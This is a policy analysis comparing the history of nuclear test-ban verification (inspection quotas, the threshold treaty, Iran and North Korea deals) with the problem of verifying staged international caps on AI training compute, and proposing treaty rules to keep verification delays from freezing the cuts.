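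By the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed in outline on a threshold ban, with a voluntary halt to smaller underground tests. Eisenhower's advisers also wanted to settle the number of inspections, the staffing of posts and the voting rules of the control commission, according to the State Department's *Draft Paper with Eisenhower's Revisions* (1960). The leaders were to decide the number of inspections and the length of the halt at a summit in Paris in May. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit was lost for a reason unrelated to seismology.

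### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators next tried to ban all nuclear tests, and the argument narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of an unexplained tremor. The American figure began as a sampling rule. Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator in the disarmament talks, recalls in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Washington wanted one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists estimated at most 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections, while American scientists estimated perhaps 100, which gave 20.

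Research on detection then reduced the number of unidentified events, and in late 1962 Dean told the Soviet side that eight to ten inspections might be enough. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven. Under the original rule, seven inspections would have been enough only for 35 or fewer unidentified events a year. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that his officials disagreed about the number.

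The Soviets did not derive their number this way. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three inspections in August 1960 and none in November 1961. It offered two or three at the end of 1962. A note printed with Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, quotes Khrushchev as explaining that he thought inspection unnecessary and had offered it only to reach agreement. He also believed that Dean had already suggested two to four inspections, which Dean flatly denied.

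The difference between three and seven inspections affects the chance of detecting an illegal test. Suppose 60 unidentified events occur in a year, inspectors visit a random selection of them, and every visit to an illegal test exposes it.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single illegal test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |
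| 20 | 33% | 88% |

Real inspectors would have improved these chances by choosing the most suspicious events, but they might also have searched the right place and found nothing. Under the simple assumptions, seven inspections were about twice as likely as three to detect a single test, but neither number gave a good chance of doing so. Whether 12% was enough depended on what the Soviet Union could gain from one test and lose from being caught. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, therefore calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept. That description fits the final positions, though the American one started from a rule that either side could have recalculated as the instruments improved.

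Better instruments could also have replaced some inspections. If research had reduced the number of unidentified events from 60 to 20, three random visits would have had a 15% chance of catching a single test, which is higher than the chance with seven visits among 60 events. Dean asked his Soviet counterpart for scientific evidence that national instruments could identify every test. His counterpart replied that this would only prolong the discussion.

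Dean also objected that, under a very small quota, an inspecting state would hold some visits back so that it never ran out. He thought an allowance of two or three would really amount to one. A state would face the same problem under MIRI's draft if, by autumn, it had used nineteen of the twenty inspections it was allowed each year in a rival country.

By April the negotiators could not agree on what to discuss. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first and expected the rest to follow easily. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, would not agree to a number until they knew how inspections would work. Their joint letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), calls this an impasse and mentions a proposal from neutral countries to set one quota for several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly.

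None of this addressed Khrushchev's main worry. He wrote later that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records that on 15 July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The American and British envoys then agreed to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which needed no inspectors. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect in October. Underground testing continued, and the treaty had no mechanism for extending the ban to it when seismology improved.

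### Sixteen years to ratify a limit

Two teams in Moscow wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 in five weeks, according to *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* by Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation. Scientists from both sides went to the blackboard in the middle of formal meetings. The teams left the limit on test yields to the leaders. American officials had considered limits from 100 to 200 kilotons, and the leaders chose 150 at the summit. This was a real constraint, since at least 24 Soviet tests between 1972 and 1976 exceeded it.

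Because neither side could control or measure a test exactly, the negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. Agreeing in advance on what size of breach mattered did not prevent later accusations of cheating, because the uncertainty in American measurements was much larger than a slight breach. British seismologists corrected better for the difference between the Soviet and American test sites and estimated lower yields, but Ifft says the dispute went on for years before Washington accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

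Ratification depended on verification, and only the United States judged whether verification was good enough. Successive American administrations decided that instruments outside the Soviet Union could not measure Soviet tests well enough, and the Senate withheld its consent. Both governments still observed the limit from 1976, so the dispute delayed the inspections and exchanges of data but not the limit.

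In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for a complete test ban. Reagan offered instead to negotiate a step-by-step programme "limiting and ultimately ending nuclear testing" if the Soviet Union would first help solve the verification problem, and Gorbachev accepted.

The solution used a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole drilled near the one that holds the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The wave's speed close to the explosion depends on the yield, so engineers can estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the resulting data as key to bringing the treaty into force.

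The Office of Technology Assessment explains what better measurement was worth. Seismologists express their uncertainty as a factor F, meaning that the true yield lies between the estimate divided by F and the estimate multiplied by F in 95 cases out of 100. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty of F, averaging them reduces it to

F^(1/√n)

If each method's yield estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Averaging reduces only random error, so any error in the correction for the rock would remain until someone calibrated the site. After calibration, the office expected seismic methods to approach the factor of 1.3 they achieved in Nevada, the same figure given for CORRTEX. The range around a 150-kiloton estimate would then shrink from 75–300 kilotons to about 115–195.

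Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. Each side could use a cable to measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons and send inspectors to any above 35. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) explains why these thresholds were set so far below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Previously, a state could hide a 300-kiloton explosion by making it look half its size. Under the protocols, it would have to make the explosion look smaller than 35 kilotons, less than an eighth of its size, to avoid having inspectors at the test.

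The committee also had a sensible way to decide whether this was enough. It asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how much cheating would be militarily significant and the Energy Department what such cheating would require. Intelligence agencies used both answers to estimate whether they would detect it. The committee concluded that the Soviet Union could slightly exceed 150 kilotons without the United States knowing for certain, but could not exceed it significantly without a long, costly and risky effort. For example, digging a cavity large enough to muffle a 300-kiloton explosion would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

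The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before testing stopped in 1992. American teams never used their new rights, because Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in 1991.

CORRTEX dated from the mid-1970s, but the Soviet Union did not permit its use at a test site until Gorbachev accepted foreign measurements about a decade later. The promised programme of further limits did not lead to a lower threshold, and the Senate committee expressly declined to consider whether one was desirable. Soviet and American moratoriums ended testing soon afterwards, without any new finding that a lower limit was verifiable.

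### How low could the threshold go?

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment asked how small a nuclear test the United States could monitor with high confidence. It assumed that the Soviet Union would try to hide its tests and broke its answer down by explosive yield.

| Size of test | Assessment in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | High confidence even from stations outside the Soviet Union, with no credible way to hide a test |
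| Between 1–2 and 10 kilotons | Possible with stations inside the country and strict rules on cavities and industrial explosions |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | Instruments might detect a test, but there was no convincing evidence that analysts could identify it |
| Any size (a total ban) | Some tests would always be too small to monitor, so acceptance depended on weighing the risks and benefits |

Low-yield tests were harder to identify than to detect. An array of seismometers in Norway had detected a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. But a state could explode a bomb in a large underground cavity, which might make the signal 70 times weaker at low frequencies, or set it off at the same time as a large mine explosion and attribute the signal to the mine. It was not feasible to secretly build a cavity big enough to muffle more than ten kilotons. Experts' estimates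 of the lowest limit that inspectors could verify ranged from one to ten kilotons, and most thought that a good seismic network inside the country could support a limit of about five.

The office then suggested a phased approach. The two countries could begin with a limit of ten kilotons but immediately build the network needed to verify a limit of one or two. Running it would show how well seismic waves travelled through Soviet rock and how much background noise there was, which experts had until then only been able to debate. At regular reviews, the parties could lower the threshold to the level that experience with the network showed they could verify. The equivalent for compute would be to test searches for small clusters while the cap was still high, so that the parties would already have evidence when they considered lowering it.

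In additional views printed with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report, Senator John Glenn backed a stricter version proposed by the seismologists Paul Richards and Allan Lindh. The superpowers would start with a threshold of about 15 kilotons and commit to lowering it in stages over several years, reaching one kiloton in the foreseeable future. Before each reduction, they would have to show that they could monitor the new level. Of the proposals here, this is the closest to the conditional cuts described in the previous section, because it combined an advance commitment to reductions with a verification requirement before each one.

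The plan was weakest at its last stage. The Office of Technology Assessment thought reliable monitoring at one kiloton was at or beyond the limit of existing science, and the plan did not state what would happen if the demonstration failed. Glenn ultimately wanted a complete ban, which would have required governments to accept some uncertainty however good the instruments became.

Nobody adopted either plan. Yet according to the 1988 assessment, the two governments could have cut the limit from 150 kilotons to ten and still been confident of detecting violations. The office did want stations inside the Soviet Union to measure yields near a ten-kiloton limit, but Gorbachev's government was becoming open to such access. The technical obstacle to that first cut was therefore small. The plans failed because many American officials wanted to keep testing, however well seismologists could detect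 violations.

### The Senate's vote in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. It created an international monitoring network and a right to request on-site inspections. On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected it with 48 votes for and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. Opponents argued that very small tests would escape detection and that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads.

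Because the ban covered tests of any size, no result from the monitoring network could completely resolve the first objection. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would have little military use, but seismic data could not settle that question. Better monitoring could not address the second objection at all, because a senator who thought American tests were necessary would have voted no even if every other country's tests could be detected.

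The monitoring network has improved since then, and the Arms Control Association describes it as nearly complete and operating around the clock. The treaty has still not taken effect, because 44 named states must all ratify it and, according to the reference article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Verification advanced for a quarter of a century without the treaty entering into force, although most of the nuclear powers have refrained from testing for other reasons.

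### Disarmament in stages and zones

Under the principles that John McCloy and Valerian Zorin negotiated in 1961, general disarmament would proceed in stages, each with a time limit. The parties would move to the next stage only after deciding that they had carried out and verified the last one, and that any additional checks required for the next were ready to operate. A cut in a compute cap that was conditional on verification would have almost the same form.

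The principles did not say who would make that decision or what evidence would be enough. They also left out a sentence McCloy wanted, which would have let inspectors check the forces each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The two men recorded their disagreement in separate letters. Without that check, the condition could not work, because watching a state destroy weapons does not show how many it has left. If a state declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 in front of inspectors who cannot look anywhere else, they cannot tell whether it has 700 left or 1,700. Under the same limits, inspectors who watched a state dismantle AI clusters could not tell how many chips it still had.

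Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a compromise in which each country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons were in each. The other side would choose a zone, inspectors would check it thoroughly, and it would then stay open to them. More zones would open as disarmament went on, so a country would reveal everything only when it had little left to protect. The American treaty outline of April 1962 included a version of this as one possible arrangement.

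The plan is attractive because the inspected country does not know which zone will open next. If there are six zones and one opens each year, a country that hides weapons in a single zone has a one-in-six chance of exposure in the first year and a one-in-two chance by the end of the third. If it spreads them over three zones, the chance is one in two in the first year and 95% by the end of the third. These figures assume that the weapons stay where they are. A country would find it hard to move a missile unobserved, but it could move a container of AI chips from a zone about to open to one that remained closed, so inspectors would also have to control the borders between zones.

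The Soviet Union did not accept zonal inspection, and the Geneva negotiations on general disarmament produced no treaty. The first stage never began, so nobody had to decide whether the conditions for the second had been met.

### Iran's two ways to reach the next stage

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made sanctions relief depend on verification. Iran first had to remove centrifuges, ship out most of its enriched uranium and disable the core of a reactor. The IAEA, an outside body, checked these specific physical tasks and reported on 16 January 2016, three months after the deal took effect, that Iran had finished them. The United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted sanctions that same day, as planned.

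The next step, Transition Day, would come on 18 October 2023, eight years after the deal took effect, or earlier if the IAEA reached the much broader conclusion that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. The European Union was then to end more sanctions, the United States was to seek the permanent repeal of others, and Iran was to seek ratification of an agreement giving inspectors wider access.

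To reach that conclusion, the IAEA has to find no diversion from declared sites and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors looking for hidden chips under a low compute cap would face a similar task. The negotiators evidently expected that the IAEA might take years to reach the conclusion, or never reach it, since they added a date that did not depend on it. Iran had a reason to cooperate because an early finding would have brought it relief sooner, and the fixed date meant that no single unanswered question could postpone the step indefinitely.

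The plan failed for a different reason. The Department of Defense's list of treaties records that the United States ended its participation in 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and cut back inspectors' access in 2021. By the 2023 date, the IAEA had not reached its conclusion, and the European governments kept their sanctions because Iran was no longer complying. The fixed date meant that the next step did not require a finding about verification, but it could not make governments take that step after the bargain had broken down.

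### North Korea and the missing protocol

Six governments, including North Korea, the United States and China, agreed in 2005 to exchange concessions on the principle of "action for action". In October 2007, North Korea agreed to disable its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon and declare its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. In return, it would receive fuel and be removed from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

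North Korea handed over its declaration in June 2008, six months late, and demolished the reactor's cooling tower the next day. The United States then refused to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism until the parties agreed on how to check the declaration. From the American point of view this was prudent, because a false declaration would be worthless. North Korea replied that it had done what it promised and that Washington was adding a new condition. In August it stopped disabling the complex and began to restore it.

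The main dispute was about samples of material from the reactor and its waste, which scientists could analyse to estimate how much plutonium North Korea had made. Without samples, they could only compare the declaration with documents North Korea had supplied. In October, American negotiators returned from Pyongyang and reported an understanding that included sampling, and the United States removed North Korea from the list. North Korea then denied it had agreed to sampling. A meeting in Beijing in December ended without a protocol, and the six governments have not held another round. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested a nuclear weapon the following month.

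The parties made this dispute more likely by settling the exchange of concessions in 2007 and leaving the checks for later. The American concession then depended on an oral understanding that each side described differently. Bad faith may also explain the outcome, since a government with plutonium to hide would have refused sampling at any stage.

### What went with progress

In the two cases where verification allowed the next step, it had to answer only a narrow question. In 1988 scientists measured the size of an explosion at a known place and time, and in January 2016 inspectors confirmed that Iran had finished a list of tasks. Negotiations deadlocked over broader access, such as visits anywhere in the Soviet Union, checks on all remaining weapons, or samples that could reveal North Korea's past production.

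Early agreement on procedures also seems to have helped. In the 1988 experiment, Soviet and American teams tried out their measuring equipment at each other's test sites before either government had to rely on it. In 1963 and 2008, by contrast, the parties bargained over a concession before agreeing on what inspectors could do. The 1988 experiment also gave each side the same rights at the other's site, a kind of equality that Wan and colleagues associate with strong verification.

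An independent judge is a less certain advantage. The IAEA's report settled the first step in Iran within a day, but the 150-kiloton treaty succeeded without any such body. Both successes came when leaders wanted an agreement, and the same method for measuring explosions had been available under leaders who did not want one. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of a good procedure from that of political will, which may have produced the procedure.

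### Where the comparison with compute fails

A country can record the seismic waves from a rival's nuclear explosion from abroad, and it can improve its instruments without the rival's permission. Seismologists could therefore show progress in verification year after year without entering the rival's territory. A container of 116 AI chips emits no comparable signal, so inspectors of computing will usually need access to the other side's territory to show any progress.

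A nuclear test is also only one part of making a weapon. The Senate committee thought a state that needed several illegal tests would face more cost and risk with each one. But a single illegal training run can produce a finished model, so inspectors might have only one chance to catch it.

The greatest difference is that delay would do more harm under a compute cap than it did under the test limits. A 150-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1990 as in 1976, and both countries kept to the limit while they argued about how to measure it. Designers did learn to do more within the rules, as the Office of Technology Assessment points out that the limits did not stop either side from developing new types of warhead. Under a conditional cut, however, a training run at the higher cap would become more capable while the parties argued. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the effective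 compute of a run at a fixed cap would grow by a factor of 81 over four years, the time between Reagan's offer and the treaty's entry into force, and by a factor of almost five million over the fourteen years from 1976 to 1990.

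## How late verification can halt the cuts, and rules meant to prevent it

A treaty that requires a verification milestone before each cut sets no limit on how long the cut can be delayed. The verification lag is the time between the date a cut is needed and the date the parties judge verification good enough for it. If nobody ever certifies the next milestone, the cuts stop for good. The existing cap stays in force, but developers who obey it can still train more capable models every year.

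### What a delay costs

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a cut that comes t years late lets effective compute grow by a factor of g^t. The table applies this to a cap of 10^25 FLOP, using three of the estimates of g discussed earlier.

| Yearly gain, g | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cap that would undo 2 years of growth (FLOP) | H100-equivalents that could reach that cap in 100 days |
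|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3x | 9x | 27x | 1.1 × 10^24 | 130 |
| 6 | 6x | 36x | 216x | 2.8 × 10^23 | 32 |
| 16 | 16x | 256x | 4,096x | 3.9 × 10^22 | 5 |

Two years is not a long delay in arms control. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests took more than two years to enter into force even after the successful joint measurements of 1988.

A late cut also can't undo the training of models that developers completed during the delay. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about models that can do much of the work of AI research, because these could find more efficient algorithms that offset the limits on hardware. In that case g would rise during the delay, and the table would understate the delay's effect.

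### Why a late cut is harder to check

Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year, and the parties plan to lower a 10^25 FLOP cap to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year. About 190 H100-equivalents could reach the new cap in 100 days. Inspectors can't yet find clusters that small, so the parties postpone the cut. A year later, restoring the original limit on effective compute would require a cap of 2.8 × 10^23. A cluster of 100 chips could reach that in about a month, and 32 chips could reach it in 100 days, so inspectors would have to find even smaller clusters than the ones that caused the delay.

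The parties could instead make only the cut they missed, which inspectors might by then be able to check. But a run at the cap would have six times the effective compute the parties intended, and later cuts would start from that higher level.

Whether inspectors ever catch up depends on how fast they improve. Let n be the smallest cluster they can reliably find, and N the smallest that could break the cap needed at that date. If n shrinks by a factor of v each year and N by a factor of g, inspectors catch up after

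t = ln(n/N) / ln(v/g)

years, provided that v is larger than g. Take n = 10,000 chips, the size below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder. For a 10^25 cap, N starts at 1,160. With g = 3, inspectors who can find clusters a sixth as large each year catch up after about three years. At v = 4 they need seven and a half years, and at v = 3 or below they never catch up. Even the three-year case is demanding, because inspectors would by then have to find clusters of fewer than 40 chips. Nobody has measured v. Small clusters look so much like ordinary buildings that v would probably fall as the search went on.

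Chips may also spread while states wait, as Scher and colleagues expect, but mainly if the delay comes before an agreement begins. Once inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock does not grow during a freeze. If caps are very low, though, simpler chips would be enough for a violation, and a state might be able to build a secret factory to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret clusters to become a problem before secret factories do, because a factory is larger and easier to find.

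Some verification tools also become less effective over time. Better distributed training could make slow links between pods of chips a weaker safeguard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a form of training in which chips spend most of their time running the model and only a small share updating it. Slow links might not hinder this much, because running a model requires little communication between pods. A milestone based on pods could therefore be out of date by the time inspectors reached it.

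The time available to respond to cheating can shrink too. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that secretly resumed development on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumed a year later, growth in computing power would cut that to 8.6 months, and after two years to 5.7. A system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later.

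Gan also calculates how much monitoring each response time requires. A state complies if the chance of being caught in time makes a secret advance no better than cooperation. On Gan's illustrative payoffs, that chance must be at least 32%. With 12 months to respond, monitoring must expose a cheat within an average of 31 months. With 5.7 months, the average must fall to 15 months. But neither state will pay for monitoring that brings the average below 18 months, because it would cost more than the state gains from cooperating. Cooperation therefore becomes unsustainable once the response time drops below about 6.9 months.

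In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader develops faster once it restarts and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower therefore benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

### Four causes of a freeze

The simplest explanation for a freeze in the cuts is that the verification tools are late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most critical mechanisms for checking a treaty between rivals need six to eight years or more. That leaves almost no room for delay, since governments can require such mechanisms in new chips only while a few companies dominate production. If effective compute triples each year, it grows 729-fold in six years. The estimates can also slip. Scher and colleagues cite a forecast that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years, but more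 than a year after its publication they knew of no significant progress, so they restarted the two-to-five-year count. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up this work so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements.

The standard of proof may also keep rising, through the cycle of doubt and stricter demands that Daley described in War on the Rocks. A government that first asked inspectors to find 80% of test clusters might ask for 95% once they had managed it. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (Panda, 2026), helps explain why such demands succeed. The worse a technology's possible consequences, the harder governments find it to set worst-case scenarios aside. Panda and McKeon, who both have a background in nuclear weapons policy, think politics has obstructed nuclear verification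 more than technology has. Still, a higher standard isn't always a pretext. In Gan's model the monitoring needed increases with time, and a breakthrough in distributed training would be a fair reason to ask for new tests.

A party that gains from the current cap may also withhold access or certification. For example, a country with the best training methods might want large runs to stay legal because its developers get the most out of them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how a state can stop cooperating without formally leaving. Finke notes that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from then until it expired in February 2026. Under a conditional cut, a state could legally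 keep the higher cap by postponing a few inspections, without having to announce a suspension.

The last cause is deadlock in the body that certifies milestones. The vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues make this possible, because both governments might want the cut and still disagree about what a test result means.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
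| Late tools | Inspectors with full access fail blind tests in both countries | A state that wants a freeze can underfund its share of the research |
| Rising standard | Inspectors meet the written standard, and a government then asks for more without citing a technical change | A new method of evasion can justify a stricter test |
| Withheld access or certification | One state refuses checks that the other allows, even when inspectors offer a less revealing method | Fear of espionage can also explain a refusal |
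| Deadlock | Both states grant full access, but their experts interpret the same results differently | A government can disguise a wish to keep the cap as a technical objection |

To tell these causes apart, the parties would have to write down the standard before the first test, log every request for access and the reply, and publish test scores and votes with reasons. Offering a less revealing check is probably the best test of motive. A state that mainly fears espionage has reason to accept a sealed device that reports only whether a run exceeded the cap. If a state refuses several such devices that its own engineers helped design, it more likely wants to keep the higher cap.

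### Rules that could prevent a freeze

Six rules might prevent or shorten a freeze. In the table, "original analysis" marks ideas that are not in the treaty drafts discussed earlier.

| Rule | Cause it mainly addresses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts take effect on a set date unless tests show that verification has failed | Rising standard, deadlock | Original analysis |
| Cuts take effect at a milestone or a deadline, whichever comes first | Late tools, deadlock | Adapted from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran; its use for a compute cap is original analysis |
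| Provisional cuts lapse if inspectors do not reach the milestone | Late tools | Extended from the emergency powers in Scher and colleagues' draft; the link to verification is original analysis |
| The parties must fund and test verification | Late tools | Fist and colleagues and Scher and colleagues urge the research; a binding duty is original analysis |
| No single party can veto certification | Deadlock, withheld certification | MIRI's earlier draft allowed majority votes on emergency changes; their use for milestones is original analysis |
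| The first cut is larger, while inspectors look only for big clusters | Late tools | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for a low cap from the start; matching it to what inspectors can see is original analysis |

### Cuts that go ahead by default

If a cut is conditional on verification, the higher cap stays in force while there is doubt about whether verification works. The parties could reverse this default by setting a date for each cut and cancelling the cut only if tests show that verification has failed. A deadlocked panel or a new demand for proof could not then stop the cut.

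Reversing the burden of proof makes a large difference. Suppose a test team hides 30 clusters. Under one rule, the cut goes ahead only if inspectors find at least 28 of them. Under the other, it goes ahead unless they find 20 or fewer. If the tests are independent, the chances are:

| True detection rate | Cut goes ahead if inspectors must prove success | Cut goes ahead unless tests prove failure |
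|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 41% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 4% | 94% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 59% |
| 50% | nearly 0% | 2% |

With a detection rate of 80%, requiring proof of success would usually block the cut, while requiring proof of failure would usually allow it. The second rule therefore makes sense only if both governments would accept a detection rate of about 70% or 80%. If either government believes it needs 95%, the rule would often impose a cut which that government considers unsafe.

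A state that wanted to keep the higher cap would also have a new reason to sabotage the tests. The treaty could require a state that obstructs a test to make its cut anyway, while allowing its rival to postpone its own. But a government willing to obstruct inspectors might not obey that rule either.

A deadline goes further, because the cut takes effect on that date even if inspectors have failed every test, or earlier if they reach the milestone first. The 2015 deal with Iran used this design for sanctions relief. With a compute cap, the parties could work out the deadline from the growth in effective compute they would tolerate. If they would accept a threefold increase, the deadline would be one year at an annual growth factor of g = 3, a little over seven months at g = 6 and less than five months at g = 16.

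If a cut takes effect at a deadline even when verification is unfinished, a state can refuse inspections until then, and its rival must lower its cap without knowing whether the refusing state has done the same. Deadlines are therefore safest for small cuts at high caps, where satellites and other national technical means could reveal a large violation without the other state's cooperation. For a cut from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, a deadline would mainly benefit whichever side was better at hiding chips.

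### Cuts that can lapse

A provisional cut takes effect at once and lapses after a set time unless inspectors reach the milestone. The director-general's emergency changes in the draft by Scher and colleagues work similarly but last only thirty days, which is too short for even one round of 100-day tests. A year would be more useful, because inspectors could practise under the lower cap while it was limiting developers.

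A provisional cut is dangerous when it lapses. Suppose the parties provisionally lower the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, efficiency triples during the year, and inspectors fail, so the cut lapses. Developers could then train at 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient, and the largest legal run would have 30 times the effective compute of the largest run allowed under the lowered cap at the start of the year. Developers would also know the date in advance and could prepare for it.

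A gentler rule would raise the cap only to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This would offset the year's algorithmic progress, so a run at the cap would have the same effective compute as one at 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. But the parties would still have a lower cap than before, without the verification they had asked for.

Temporary limits put the burden on whoever wants them to continue. Finke notes that START I had a term of 15 years and provided for five-year extensions. The parties extended New START for five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended. If relations were poor when a provisional cut came up for renewal, a party could end it just by doing nothing.

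### Paying for the tools in advance

Governments could do much of the technical work before they agree on any cut. Scher and colleagues recommend research into on-chip controls, pilot projects using satellite data and public information, and a US interagency group to plan for location checks. Panda also advises technical preparation even when a political opening seems unlikely.

A treaty could make this advice binding by requiring each party to pay a fixed share of the research and host a fixed number of blind tests a year. A party that failed to meet either requirement would lose its right to block a cut on the ground that verification was inadequate. If the extra money shortened development from six years to three, effective compute would grow 27-fold during that time instead of 729-fold, assuming g = 3.

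However, spending may not achieve such a reduction. A government could meet its quota by installing impressive equipment that misses hidden clusters. Each side also learns from shared research how the other would detect evasion. Even so, this is the least risky of the six rules, because it forces no one to accept an unverified cut. Governments could start now, without a treaty. The rule would do little about a government that already had good enough tools but refused to let inspectors use them.

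### Certification without a veto

If the certifying panel needed five votes out of seven, as in the ladder described earlier, neither superpower could block a result with its own members alone. Alternatively, the panel's finding could stand unless both governments rejected it. Either rule would break a deadlock, but a panel can only judge the evidence it has, so the treaty would also have to count missing evidence against the state that withheld it.

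A superpower that lost a vote could still leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over its AI clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It is hard to imagine anyone enforcing this against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

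Stronger deterrents to withdrawal have been suggested. Each superpower could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or new chips could require regular approval from several countries. Governments could also place key data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. With any of these, a government would lose more by leaving, but it would also be more reluctant to join.

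### Cutting further at the start

A larger first cut gives the parties a margin that algorithmic progress then uses up. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by g each year, the margin from a cap set B times lower than necessary lasts ln B / ln g years. A tenfold margin lasts about two years at g = 3, 15 months at g = 6 and ten months at g = 16. If verification falls behind schedule during that time, the parties can miss a cut without exceeding the level of effective compute they originally feared.

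The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a related reason for starting low, which is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. It compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the right response is to brake hard. Its own limit of 10^24 FLOP is accordingly low, but a cap based on what inspectors can detect would be much higher. Inspectors could probably verify a cap of about 10^27 FLOP with today's tools, so negotiators might adopt that level immediately instead of approaching it in steps. Going straight to 10^26 would make the cap ten times lower but would rely on detecting clusters that a determined state could probably hide.

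Early preparation would also make the search for hidden chips easier. Scher and colleagues suggest that states collect intelligence on each other's clusters before the agreement takes effect. Each could then compare its own list with its rival's declarations and ask about any missing sites. The main drawback of a large first cut is political, because developers would lose the most valuable runs at once, before governments had seen whether the agreement worked.

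Slower algorithmic progress would reduce the harm from each delay. If research restrictions reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a two-year delay would increase effective compute by a factor of 2.25 instead of 9. But someone would have to verify compliance with the restrictions too. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal a lot. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that verification would become harder if AI systems able to do such research were widely available.

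### When a halt is the right result

Supporters of conditional cuts can reply that the condition is meant to halt cuts that can't be verified. If inspectors can't check a cap, each government knows that the other could cheat, so even a state that had meant to comply may be tempted to cheat.

In Gan's model, if monitoring stays at the level that was just enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, the chance of catching a secret advance in time falls from 32% to 17% after two years. Cheating then becomes more attractive than cooperating, with a payoff of 2.8 against 2.5 on Gan's numbers. An unverified cut could have the same effect immediately by making violations easier to hide.

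False accusations would probably increase as well. The screening method in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 1% of sites, produced 200 false alarms among data centres above 0.1 megawatts. It would produce only 3 to 13 among those above 10 megawatts, according to estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A government that received hundreds of alarms about its rival could easily find one that seemed to justify leaving the agreement.

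Automatic cuts would also weaken a state's reason to cooperate with inspectors. Under a conditional cut, a state that wants its rival to reduce has to let verification succeed, but if the rival must reduce anyway, the state can keep its secrets and still get that reduction. Baker raises the possibility that verification problems could make AI agreements infeasible even if states agreed on the rules. If so, imposing an unverified cut would not save the agreement, and might destroy a higher cap that was working.

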